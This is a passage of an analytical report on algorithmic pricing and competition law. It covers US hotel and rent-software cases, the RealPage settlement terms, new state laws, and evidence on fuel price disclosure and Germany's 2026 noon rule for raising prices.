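The main US cases concern pricing software that an outside company supplies to several competing sellers. Lawyers compare the alleged conspiracy to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. To prove price fixing, plaintiffs must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the customers.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used revenue management software from the same supplier, Cendyn. The trial court rejected the claims that the hotels had conspired with each other and that their separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability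 for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* summarises the ruling as finding that competitors do not break the law merely by each adopting similar pricing tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case to proceed. It was the first federal appeals court to do so, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The complaint alleges that Atlantic City casino-hotels continuously sent their non-public room prices and occupancy figures to Rainmaker, a program that Cendyn now owns. Rainmaker allegedly processed each hotel's data together with its competitors' data and returned recommended rates several times a day, which loaded automatically into the hotel's system. Staff could override a rate, but Cendyn allegedly told them to do so only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often its staff overrode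 rates. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations.

The plaintiffs also allege that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because its guests also gamble. The court therefore reasoned that each hotel acted against its own interest by not cutting rates while rooms stood empty, unless it knew that the others would keep their rates up too.

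The hotels had adopted the software at various times over 14 years, which the trial court thought counted against a conspiracy. The Third Circuit disagreed, partly because such software adapts to new data. Coordination might therefore begin long after a hotel installs the program, once its competitors have started sharing their data too. This reasoning matters for any learning algorithm because a court need not assume that collusion began on the day of purchase.

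In this ruling, the court had to take the allegations as true and drew no conclusions about how Rainmaker really works. It rejected a comparison with petrol stations that all happen to use the same pricing formulas in a spreadsheet, because the complaint alleges that the hotels exchanged confidential data and relied on one another to follow the recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant difference between the two appeals, and Holland & Knight (2026) also focus on it.

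If two sellers each run their own Q-learning program, they have no common supplier, no pooled data and no recommendation to follow. Their prices may still move in parallel, but neither court would treat that as sufficient.

### What rent-setting software may still use

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents, is unusually specific about learning. The department sued in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. It alleged that RealPage trained its models and recommended rents using confidential data from competing landlords, and designed the software to align their prices. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement by distinguishing runtime operation, when the software prices a particular apartment, from training, when RealPage uses data to build or adjust its models.

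The main limits are:

- At runtime, the software may use the landlord's own data and public data, but generally not competitors' non-public data.
- Non-public training data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
- Non-public rents must stay out of training altogether, except in a model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer.
- The three existing models may distinguish between states and larger regions, but not between smaller areas. New models trained on non-public data may not distinguish between any areas within the country.

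Some exceptions remain. For example, if a landlord has less than two years of data for a building and no comparable building of its own, RealPage may use data from another landlord's building in a different metropolitan area.

The settlement also changes how the software works. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could go above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage must now let recommended rents go below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and the landlord must choose that percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code. The decree lasts seven years unless the government ends it early after four.

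RealPage agreed to follow the proposed decree's terms while it awaited court approval. The government continued to support the terms after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). A settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July 2026, still describes the court's entry of the RealPage decree as a future event. Courthouse News reported that in March 2026 the court approved a separate decree against Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units.

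The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge is stricter about training than the RealPage decree, because it bars Willow Bridge from training its own software on other companies' non-public data of any age. But Willow Bridge may buy software that complies with the RealPage decree, including software trained on competitors' year-old data. Both settlements still allow the use of public data. The Willow Bridge settlement defines such data broadly to include asking rents, advertised discounts, availability and other information that the general public can readily get, including through a paid subscription. The definition also covers prices and discounts that a landlord gives to anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter.

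A federal court has approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), and a group of states is still pursuing claims against RealPage and three landlords.

### New laws and a proposed one

Legislators have mostly followed the same approach as these cases and targeted shared software or shared data.

| Measure | Status | Does it cover sellers that learn separately from public prices? |
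|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Took effect in January 2026 | No, because it concerns algorithms that at least two parties use |
| New York's law on rent-setting software | Took effect in December 2025 | Not outside rental housing, and within it the target is software that coordinates landlords |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | US Senate bill, introduced in January 2025 | Its ban does not, because it concerns competitors' non-public data |
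| European Commission guidelines on Article 102 | September 2026 | Possibly, if the sellers are collectively dominant and abuse that position |

California's AB 325 applies to a "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitor data, which can be public, to influence prices. Using one is illegal only as part of an agreement or conspiracy that restrains trade, or when someone coerces another party into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's main antitrust statute, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs still have to prove the agreement later.

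New York's law applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on those recommendations. The definition does not exempt public data, which makes it stricter than the RealPage settlement. It is less clear whether the law covers a landlord that writes its own program to read rivals' advertisements, because the law treats using the covered software as an agreement between landlords not to compete.

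The Senate bill would prohibit pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data or were trained on it. In some cases it would also let courts presume an agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm, which would remove much of the difficulty in *Gibson*. A program that learns only from posted prices and its own sales would comply with the ban from the start and could keep learning.

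### Should the legal test change?

In a 2019 article, Harrington proposes making certain pricing rules unlawful in themselves. Courts concentrate on communication between managers because they cannot see the strategies in managers' heads, but investigators can read or run a program's strategy. Harrington suggests that researchers let programs learn in simulated markets, look for features that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and test what happens when those features are prohibited. The law could then ban those features, whether a person wrote them or a program learned them.

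This ban would cover sellers that learn alone, but the prohibited features might be hard to define. A reward and punishment scheme responds to a rival's price cut with a lower price, and so does an ordinary competitor trying to keep its customers. The ban would also have to apply to the program after it has learned, because software that passes inspection when a firm installs it may learn a prohibited rule months later.

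Harrington has also proposed testing shared suppliers by checking whether the average price among the firms using the software rises as more competitors adopt it. A supplier that tries to maximise its clients' combined profit will avoid having one client take customers from another, and it has more sales to protect as it gains clients.

The pattern appears in a calculation that uses the market Calvano and colleagues simulated, but with four sellers. In this calculation, the clients set prices to maximise their combined profit, and every other seller maximises its own.

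| Sellers using the software | Price the clients charge | Price the others charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.05 | none left |

If the software instead maximised each client's profit separately, every seller would charge 1.33 however many used it. In a real market, prices could also rise with adoption because firms tend to buy the software when demand is growing, so a court would have to rule out that explanation. The test also works only when sellers share a supplier, so it cannot be applied to programs that learn separately.

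Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the Sherman Act already covers programs that learn separately, if courts read "agreement" according to its economic purpose. Sethi says courts tolerate tacit collusion between people for two practical reasons. First, parallel prices do not show whether firms coordinated or responded to the same costs and demand. Second, a judge who found coordination would have no good remedy short of setting prices or stopping firms from publishing them.

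Sethi thinks that software removes both obstacles. A court can have experts run a learning program in a simulated market and see whether it learns to reward high prices and punish low ones. If it does, the court can order the firm to use a different program, without having to set the firm's prices or hide them from buyers. If the firm chose a harmful program it could have avoided, that choice turns lawful tacit collusion into what Sethi calls a tacit agreement, a category that courts already recognise.

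Proof remains difficult. Den Boer and colleagues showed that a program can seem to punish a forced price cut without following a punishment scheme, and that other programs raise prices with no punishment at all. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* cites work by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in which a seller with a simple fixed strategy faces a learning rival, and prices end above the competitive level. Neither seller makes a threat, so Sethi's test would probably find nothing. Even if a seller is ordered to replace its program, the new one will learn in the same market, perhaps with the same result.

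Courts have not adopted this reading. In a case about Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, a judge let the Federal Trade Commission's claim continue but treated the use of the algorithm as the conduct of a single firm. Sethi reads the ruling to mean that only the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to such conduct, and only if the firm had anticompetitive intent. That intent would be hard to show if the firm merely told its software to maximise profit.

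The Justice Department relies on existing principles. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in its Antitrust Division, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that he also cautioned against reading too much into the Atlantic City case, since a criminal prosecution would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

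Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued for the old principles with an example that the Third Circuit quotes. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The comparison works well for a shared supplier, but not when each firm has its own program, because then nobody collects every firm's plans and tells them all what to charge.

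### What software can learn after a data ban

The programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues used only posted prices and their own profits, so a ban on using competitors' confidential data would not have affected them.

For shared software, the ban removes access to competitors' signed leases, which helps landlords coordinate. A landlord that quietly offers a new tenant a free month can undercut its competitors without changing its advertised rent, and a program that sees everyone's signed leases would detect this. Without those leases, the program can respond quickly only to competitors' advertised rents or to vacancies in the apartments it prices. In theory, this makes secret price cuts more attractive and high rents harder to sustain.

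The 12-month delay on training data would not be enough by itself. The threat of permanent competition could still deter a patient firm from secretly cutting its price, even if the cut came to light only after a year, as it could under a year-long price freeze. The other limits matter more. RealPage must keep almost all non-public rents out of training, and its models cannot single out a neighbourhood or even a city, so the old data should not show a landlord which nearby competitor undercut it.

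But the software can adapt to the data ban. Landlords still publish their asking rents, and RealPage may feed those rents to every client each day. If the programs learn to respond to advertised rents, landlords may compete less on those rents and more through private discounts, which help only the tenants who get them. Landlords can also replace the shared product with their own. Willow Bridge already has one, called RaMi, and its settlement allows RaMi to use public data. If many landlords used their own programs, and those programs learned separately, the data ban would move the market towards the arrangement that current law covers least.

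All this is theory. The Justice Department predicts that the runtime limit will help restore competition, but its settlement papers contain no measurements of rents after the software has re-learned under the limit. Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rental housing also doesn't show what would happen if landlords kept the software but lost the shared data.

### Why learning programs pass information anyway

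A legislator might go further and try to stop pricing programs from exchanging any useful information, including what they infer from each other's behaviour. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria* proves that this conflicts with learning. The proof relies on regret, which measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing its past prices according to a fixed rule.

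One such rule replaces every past choice with the same single choice. The other replaces one choice with another wherever it occurred, for instance changing every price of 1.9 to 1.7. A program with no regret about any swap has made full use of whatever its own choices reveal about the market. If it has also earned more than it would have by making any single choice throughout, its varying choices must have reflected something valuable about what the other side was doing.

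The paper illustrates this with three options whose payoffs change halfway through. The version here has 100 rounds and uses abstract numbers as payoffs rather than profits from the two-seller market.

| Option | Payoff in rounds 1–50 | Payoff in rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The program has no advance information about the change, so it has to choose A in the first 50 rounds, which earns it 25. Otherwise it would have regret if conditions stayed the same. After the change, it can choose A at most 25 more times, because after that its rounds with A would have lost money overall, and swapping A for C would have been better. In the remaining rounds it has to choose B, because choosing C would give it regret. It therefore finishes with at least 25. Any single option would have earned 0 or less over the 100 rounds, so the program gained at least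 25 by adapting to the change.

In the full proof, the changing conditions come from a second program that moves gradually from a slightly worse option to a better one, as many standard learning methods do. Each program has data only on what its own options earned or would have earned, not on what the other chooses. For any program that avoids swap regret against such a rival, there are games in which the pair never settles into an outcome where both use their information fully and neither gains from it. These programs cannot reach such an outcome by learning, even though a computer that knows all the payoffs can calculate one quickly.

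The games are built to produce this result, and the paper acknowledges that they may not represent typical markets. It also cites proofs that some learning programs reach the competitive price in certain pricing games. At that price, no seller gains by adapting to the others' choices, so those games don't require a continuing flow of valuable information. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every market.

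The paper goes too far in counting the California and New York laws, the Senate bill and the Justice Department's action among misguided attempts to suppress information exchange. AB 325 does not cover most learning software, and the RealPage decree permits the use of public data and a landlord's own results. The programs in the proof never see each other's confidential data, so the theorem does not imply that sellers need to pool such data to compete. The paper itself recommends closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

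The theorem is a stronger objection to a rule that tries to make programs fully independent. Even if a regulator hid every rival's price, each program would still detect a fall in its own profit when a rival undercut it. A program that did not respond to that fall could not coordinate with its rival, but it also could not learn to compete.

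## Does disclosure of prices or algorithms lower prices?

Disclosure rules make sellers reveal more, unlike the laws on shared data, which limit what sellers know about each other. A government can require sellers to publish their prices, to tell customers that an algorithm set the price, or to give a regulator the details of the algorithm. Only price publication has been used for long in real markets, and most of the evidence comes from petrol stations before learning software was common.

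### Buyers and rivals read the same list

A public price list helps buyers find cheaper sellers, so a price cut wins more customers. The list also helps rivals notice the cut and respond sooner. Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, warn that such lists are especially likely to help sellers coordinate when software sets the prices, as is now usual for fuel. A learning pricing algorithm can also learn from the list how its rivals respond to price changes.

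Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, model the buyers' side. Some buyers know every price and go to the cheapest seller, while the others pick a seller at random. If nobody will pay more than 2.50 and sellers have no costs, the average price that buyers pay works out as

2.50 × (1 − share of buyers who know every price)

Suppose 15% of buyers know every price, and a price list informs a fifth of the rest. The informed share rises to 32%, and the average price falls from about 2.13 to 1.70. If 30% of buyers knew every price to begin with, the same list lowers the average from 1.75 to 1.40, which saves buyers less.

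The sellers in this model always know each other's prices, so a published price list can't help them coordinate. A list can help sellers who don't already see each other's prices, because rivals respond to price cuts sooner. By the earlier calculation for frozen prices, undercutting is profitable only if a rival takes more than 18 rounds to respond. If a rival used to need 24 rounds to notice a cut, undercutting was profitable, but it stops being profitable once a list shows the cut after one round.

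### Germany: lower prices, before the software arrived

Germany's public database of fuel prices, which later made the study of pricing software possible, began in September 2013. Montag and colleagues compared German stations with stations in France, where a similar rule had applied since 2007. They took German prices from before the database began from about 17 million reports that drivers had sent to a smartphone app. They gave more weight to French stations whose prices had moved like German prices before the database began, and compared prices at 5 pm, around when most drivers fill up.

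Petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. Margins at 5 pm fell by roughly 3 cents per litre for petrol and 2 cents for diesel, compared with a typical margin of about 11 cents. The effect was largest in January 2014, when public interest in price apps was still high, then settled at 1–2% for both fuels. In a summary of the research, Montag gives larger falls of four to six cents for petrol and two to four cents for diesel.

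The difference between the fuels supports the explanation that prices fell because buyers were better informed. Diesel drivers travel almost twice as far in a year as petrol drivers, and before the database they reported 64% more prices per car, so they had less to learn from it. The same stations sell both fuels, so the difference is hard to attribute to the sellers. Prices also fell further where local radio stations began reading out the cheapest offers.

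Breiderhoff and Dewenter cite earlier research, some of it by Dewenter, that compared Germany with other European countries and found that prices rose slightly after the database began. Montag and colleagues made a similar comparison as a check and still found that prices fell.

None of this evidence covers what happens once algorithms have re-learned. The main analysis ends in August 2014, almost three years before pricing software became widely available to German stations. Prices have since begun to change more often, which may favour sellers because software can respond to a listed price immediately, while drivers need time to reach the station. ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) reports that the number of daily price cycles rose from one to seven or eight, and that stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day before Germany's 2026 reform. *Tackling High Fuel Prices*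 (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) reports that drivers often complained that a price had changed again by the time they arrived.

Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a German company with 100 stations, told an industry meeting that the database had not meaningfully changed average prices (Forecourt Trader, 2026). This is one manager's impression, and prices might have risen without the database. The study of pricing software found higher margins even though prices were public, so disclosure did not prevent the increase. The study can't show whether disclosure contributed to the increase, because every German station was subject to the same rule.

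### Chile: higher margins where few drivers searched

In Chile, a similar system had the opposite effect. From March 2012, petrol stations had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The government started with the region around Santiago and added the rest of the country in stages until July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used the staggered start to compare stations already on the website with those yet to join.

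Margins rose by about 9%, or 6 to 7 pesos per litre. The estimate was almost the same when Luco excluded data from after August 2012, so most of the increase must have come quickly. The six cities in his data joined in only four groups, so the estimate is less certain than the number of stations might suggest, although he used statistical methods suited to so few groups.

Changes in margins varied widely around the average, from a rise of around 12% in the poorest areas to a fall of 4% in the richest. Searches on a price app explain much of this pattern. Margins increased with the number of searches where people searched little, but fell where they searched a lot. The app's records do not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on competitors, which may be why a little searching was associated with higher margins.

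Luco also cites research on Perth, Australia, where stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate. A study that ends after a year or two may therefore miss the most important response to a disclosure rule, even when people set the prices. Software might learn to coordinate much sooner, but the Chilean and Australian evidence can't show how much sooner.

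### Why the results differ

Disclosure was better suited to lowering prices in Germany, where many buyers used the new database of fuel prices and sellers learned little from it. Within a year, 44 websites and apps were passing the prices on to drivers. Sellers learned little because the big oil companies already made their stations collect nearby competitors' prices several times a day. In Denmark, by contrast, publishing the prices of ready-mixed concrete raised them, and the government soon dropped the policy. Montag attributes such increases to producers finding it easier to detect secret price cuts.

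The published version of the German study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), concludes that disclosure works best when buyers know little beforehand, many sellers compete, and campaigns draw attention to the prices. But more searching may not always help. Cabral, Schober and Woll, in *Search and Equilibrium Prices*, found that diesel prices in Dortmund were highest where either very few or very many buyers searched. They argue that sellers can exploit buyers who don't search, while heavy searching makes competition so costly that sellers prefer to collude. In Chile, by contrast, margins were highest at intermediate levels of search. Luco's figures on searching are correlations, so they don't show how margins would change if more people used the app.

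Hiding prices from sellers would not reliably lower them either. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied a petrol market in which one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept their access. Margins rose. They argue that a company that cannot follow its rivals' prices closely is committed to its own, which weakens competition.

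### Listing only the cheapest stations

Austria's official fuel price website shows the ten stations nearest to a driver but gives prices only for the five cheapest. A station that charges more than most of its neighbours loses this free advertising, so it has an extra reason to cut its price.

Martin (2024), in *Market transparency and consumer search*, estimated how a rule of this kind would work in Germany. In his model, buyers decide whether to use a price website, and stations set their prices accordingly. Buyers do best when the site lists only the cheapest 20% of prices, which means one station in markets with fewer than five and two in larger ones. They then spend 1.5% less than if the site listed every price. In an earlier draft, Martin also notes that buyers may miss a more expensive station that would have suited them better, for instance because it is closer.

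These predictions come from a model based on German data. They are for a stricter rule than Austria's, and the stations in the model do not use learning algorithms. According to Breiderhoff and Dewenter, field studies of Austria have found either lower prices or no clear change. These studies cannot easily separate the effect of the list from that of the limits on price increases, which Austria introduced at about the same time. Private apps now show more prices than the official site, which weakens stations' incentive to be among the cheapest.

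Breiderhoff and Dewenter expect a partial list to make coordination harder, but it may do little to hide undercutting. If a station cuts its price enough to join the cheapest five, the list shows the new price to competitors as well as drivers. A learning algorithm could therefore still respond to the cuts that matter most for coordination. But a place on the list also makes low prices more profitable, and an algorithm would learn this too. No study seems to have tested which effect is stronger once algorithms have re-learned.

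### What simulated learners do with more information

Simulations can measure prices after algorithms have learned, but none of those available here exactly reproduces a public price list. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) comes close, with two Q-learning sellers that always had access to each other's last prices. Demand switched at random between high and low, and an outside body disclosed the current level either to both sellers or to neither.

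At a price of p, buyers wanted 10 − p units when demand was high and 6 − p when it was low. Colluding sellers who know whether demand is high or low charge 5 when it is high and 3 when it is low, and earn a combined 17 a round on average. If they don't know, they always charge 4 and earn an average of 16. Patient sellers should therefore profit from the information. In theory, impatient sellers may do worse with it, because undercutting becomes very tempting when they know that demand is high.

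The programs did the opposite, earning more without the information when the discount factor was high and more with it when the factor was low. Wang and Ye found the same reversal in a version of the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. Hiding information from patient programs could therefore raise prices. But each pair learned from scratch under a single rule, and the information was about demand rather than a rival's price cuts, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a government started or stopped publishing prices after the programs had settled.

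In another simulation, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (*By Fair Means or Foul*, 2024) trained neural networks to set prices. Sellers that saw only their own prices reached high prices, much like sellers that saw everyone's. This is another reason not to expect prices to fall just because a government stops publishing them, although Calvano and colleagues found near-competitive prices when algorithms had no memory.

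Making search easier can also lead the programs to learn higher prices. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, the low prices were more likely when buyers had high search costs. With no search costs, the average price was 1.70, well above the competitive level. The comparison is again between programs trained separately, not between prices before and after a disclosure rule.

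### Telling customers that an algorithm set the price

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price to display a notice next to the price. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Proskauer, *Your Data, Your Price*, 2026). The law does not forbid such pricing (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a business that ignores a warning may have to pay up to $1,000 per violation.

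The law applies to prices set using customers' personal data, not to coordination between sellers. A shop that charges one customer more than another because of their shopping history must show the notice, even if it faces strong competition, but two petrol stations whose pricing programs have learned to keep prices high do not have to show it if they charge everyone the same price without using personal data.

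If a notice drove customers away, personalised prices would earn less, and the algorithm might learn to lower them or the firm might stop using personal data. But if every seller displayed the same notice, customers would have little reason to switch. There appears to be no study of how prices changed after New York's law took effect, either immediately or after algorithms had adapted.

Some legislators have moved on to bans. *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Maryland and Connecticut had barred retailers from using personal data to customise prices. New York City's council approved a ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. A ban may protect customers from unfair treatment, but in theory it could help sellers coordinate, because competitors can monitor one public price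 far more easily than thousands of private offers.

### Giving a regulator the algorithm

A firm could give a regulator its program's code and settings, a description of the program's goal and data, a copy of what the program has learned so far, or a continuing record of its inputs, prices and updates. The code stays accurate until someone changes it but may reveal little about future prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that the same Q-learning program can settle on high or competitive prices depending on what it tried while exploring.

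Simpler software can be just as hard to judge from a description. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds, as Wu and Zeevi did, that programs that estimate demand and ignore rivals can reach high prices. A regulator reading an accurate description of such a program would find no punishment scheme.

A copy of the Q-table is more informative, but it can go out of date while the code stays the same. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. On the day the firm files its table, the entry for staying at 1.925 is 6.75 and the entry for cutting to 1.662 is 6.70, so the program keeps its price high. Then its rival stops retaliating. Each time the program tries 1.662, it earns 0.412 and reaches a situation worth 6.75, which moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards

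0.412 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.82

After five tries the estimate is just above 6.75, and the program starts undercutting. Only one of the table's 3,375 cells had to change.

How long this takes depends mainly on exploration. If the program picks a random price in 1% of rounds, it tries each of the 15 prices about once every 1,500 rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, five tries take about seven weeks, or about five days if the program explores in 10% of rounds. A program that no longer explores might never make the five tries, and its filed table could stay accurate until costs, competitors or the rules changed. A language model that reads the last 100 rounds has an entirely new price history in its prompt after about 17 hours. These figures are illustrative. No study seems to have measured how quickly real filings go out of date.

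Germany's 2026 fuel law instead requires oil companies to give the competition authority information about their prices and costs and to justify price increases. Breiderhoff and Dewenter expect this to make excessive prices easier to prove. The information remains useful when pricing software re-learns because it covers prices and costs rather than how the software works. But firms could learn which increases the authority accepts and keep theirs just within the limit.

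Filing an algorithm with a regulator does not change the profit from a high price, so filing alone would not lead the software to learn a lower one. Prices might fall if managers expected scrutiny and chose more cautious software, or if the regulator tested the program and ordered changes. No study appears to have compared prices before and after firms had to file their pricing algorithms. To test a program usefully, the regulator would need dated copies of what the program had learned, the prices it charged at the time, and new copies whenever its behaviour changed.

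## What happens when the law limits when prices may rise?

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The same package of rules requires oil companies to justify price increases. Many German stations already use pricing software. Economists have measured what happened in the first weeks, and the longer-term evidence comes from Austria and Western Australia, which have for years restricted when petrol prices may change.

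### Why Germany chose noon

Before April, German law set no limit on how often a fuel station could change its prices. Stations changed them an average of 22 times a day, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service. Prices went through seven or eight cycles a day, each with a sharp increase followed by a series of small cuts.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, petrol rose to about €2.20 per litre and diesel to about €2.30. The economics minister announced the rule on 11 March, and parliament passed it on 26 March (Gregor 2026, *High Noon*). Its stated aims were more transparency and fewer short-term price spikes, not lower average prices.

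A breach is an administrative offence. Under the act printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's law gazette, the unit that runs the public price database passes suspected breaches to the responsible authorities in the 16 federal states, which can impose fines.

The choice of hour was controversial. Rengier and Preetz report that drivers mostly fill up between 6 and 8 pm, but a noon rule makes prices lowest just before noon. An expert had told parliament that 8 pm would work better.

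### What a common time does to competition

Under the noon rule, a station can still match a rival's cut within minutes, but neither can raise its price until the next noon. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, trained programs usually returned to high prices five to seven rounds after a forced cut. With the noon rule, a price war that starts in the afternoon lasts until noon the next day.

To see roughly how much this matters in the two-seller market, suppose the sellers can change prices every hour, demand is the same at all hours, and both charge 1.925 from noon. One cuts to 1.662 at 1 pm and gains 0.074 for an hour. The other responds at 2 pm with the competitive price of 1.473, and both stay there until noon. The seller that cut first loses 0.115 in each of those 22 hours, or about 2.5 in total. The same cut at 11 am also gains 0.074, but the rival can't respond before noon. If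 both sellers then return to 1.925 as usual, the seller that cut loses nothing afterwards. Prices are therefore likely to be high after noon, with undercutting towards the end of the cycle, perhaps starting early as each seller tries to act before the other.

The rule also makes it safer to lead a price increase. A seller that raises its price too far at noon can correct the mistake an hour later, while one that raises it too little has to wait a day. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.473 just before noon. If only one raises its price to 1.925, it loses 0.105 in the first hour and then comes back down. If both raise their price to 1.925 and hold it all day, each earns about 2.6 more than it would have by staying low. Raising the price is therefore worth trying if the seller sees more than about a 4% chance that its rival will too. These calculations illustrate the incentives and are not estimates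 for real stations.

Published models also give little reason to expect these limits to help buyers. In Obradovits's *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation* (2014), two sellers compete over two periods, and neither may charge more in the second than in the first. They respond by raising the early price and lowering the late one, which leaves their expected total profit unchanged. Buyers are worse off because some delay their purchase to save money and bear the inconvenience. In a 2026 model by Denter, summarised by ZEW, such a rule may raise average prices slightly or leave them unchanged. The counterargument is that drivers can learn a simple daily pattern and buy when prices are low, which would put more pressure on sellers.

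### The first day

Gregor compared prices on 31 March with prices on 1 April. The average station changed its petrol price about 20 times on 31 March and between six and seven times on 1 April. On 1 April, petrol cost 6 cents per litre more between noon and 3 pm than it had the day before, and 2 cents less after 9 pm. Prices also fell more slowly after the noon peak than after the previous day's peaks.

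Between midnight and 6 am on 1 April, hours before the first permitted increase, petrol already cost 4 to 5 cents more than it had the night before. Unless many stations broke the rule in its first minutes, they must have raised their prices late on 31 March. Rising wholesale costs may explain part of the increase, but one would also expect managers who knew the date to raise prices just before it.

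### Margins in the first two weeks

The main study comes from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf. The team used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April. To calculate margins, they subtracted taxes and the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp area from pump prices. They averaged the wholesale price over three days because pump prices follow it with a short delay.

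Their method is an interrupted time series. It extends the trend from before the rule and tests whether margins jump away from it on the day the rule begins:

margin = station's usual level + weekday and holiday effects + trend × days + jump (from 1 April) + change in trend × days (from 1 April)

The estimates with all these controls are below, in cents per litre. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

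| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Jump on 1 April | 5.7 (3.2 to 8.3) | 2.3 (−2.6 to 7.3) |
| Change in trend, per day | −0.10 (−0.34 to 0.15) | −0.47 (−1.14 to 0.20) |

With fewer controls, the estimated increase in petrol margins is 5.9 or 6.4 cents, which is large compared with the average margin of 8.3 cents that Assad and colleagues found for 2016 to 2018. The estimated change in diesel margins is not significant, but its interval is wide enough to include the whole petrol effect, so the study is weak evidence that diesel margins stayed the same.

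Petrol margins rose by 6.5 to 7 cents at stations that were independent or belonged to chains with fewer than 50 stations. The increase was about 0.3 cents smaller at medium-sized chains and 0.8 cents smaller at chains with 400 stations or more. ZEW suggests that large companies held back because they expected more scrutiny from regulators. The increase was about 1.2 cents larger in the south than in the west. ZEW describes the effect in the east as weak or absent in its introduction, but estimates that it was 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger than in the west.

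As the rule's design implies, the seven or eight daily price peaks gave way to one, with the highest prices between noon and 4 pm and the lowest between about 7 am and noon. Drivers who can choose when to fill up now know to do it in the morning. Those who can't, for instance on a long journey, pay more than they used to for buying at the wrong time.

The effect weakened within the two weeks. Daily petrol margins peaked at roughly 8 cents above their 31 March level, then settled at slightly below 6 cents above it. It is unclear how much further they fell. In the main estimate, the change in trend is too small to distinguish from zero. In a version that lets the jump differ by chain size, however, the estimated effect shrank by 0.4 cents a day, which would leave only about 1 cent of the small chains' 6.7-cent jump after two weeks. Part of that decline comes from the assumption that margins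 would have kept rising without the rule.

### A war, a holiday and no comparison group

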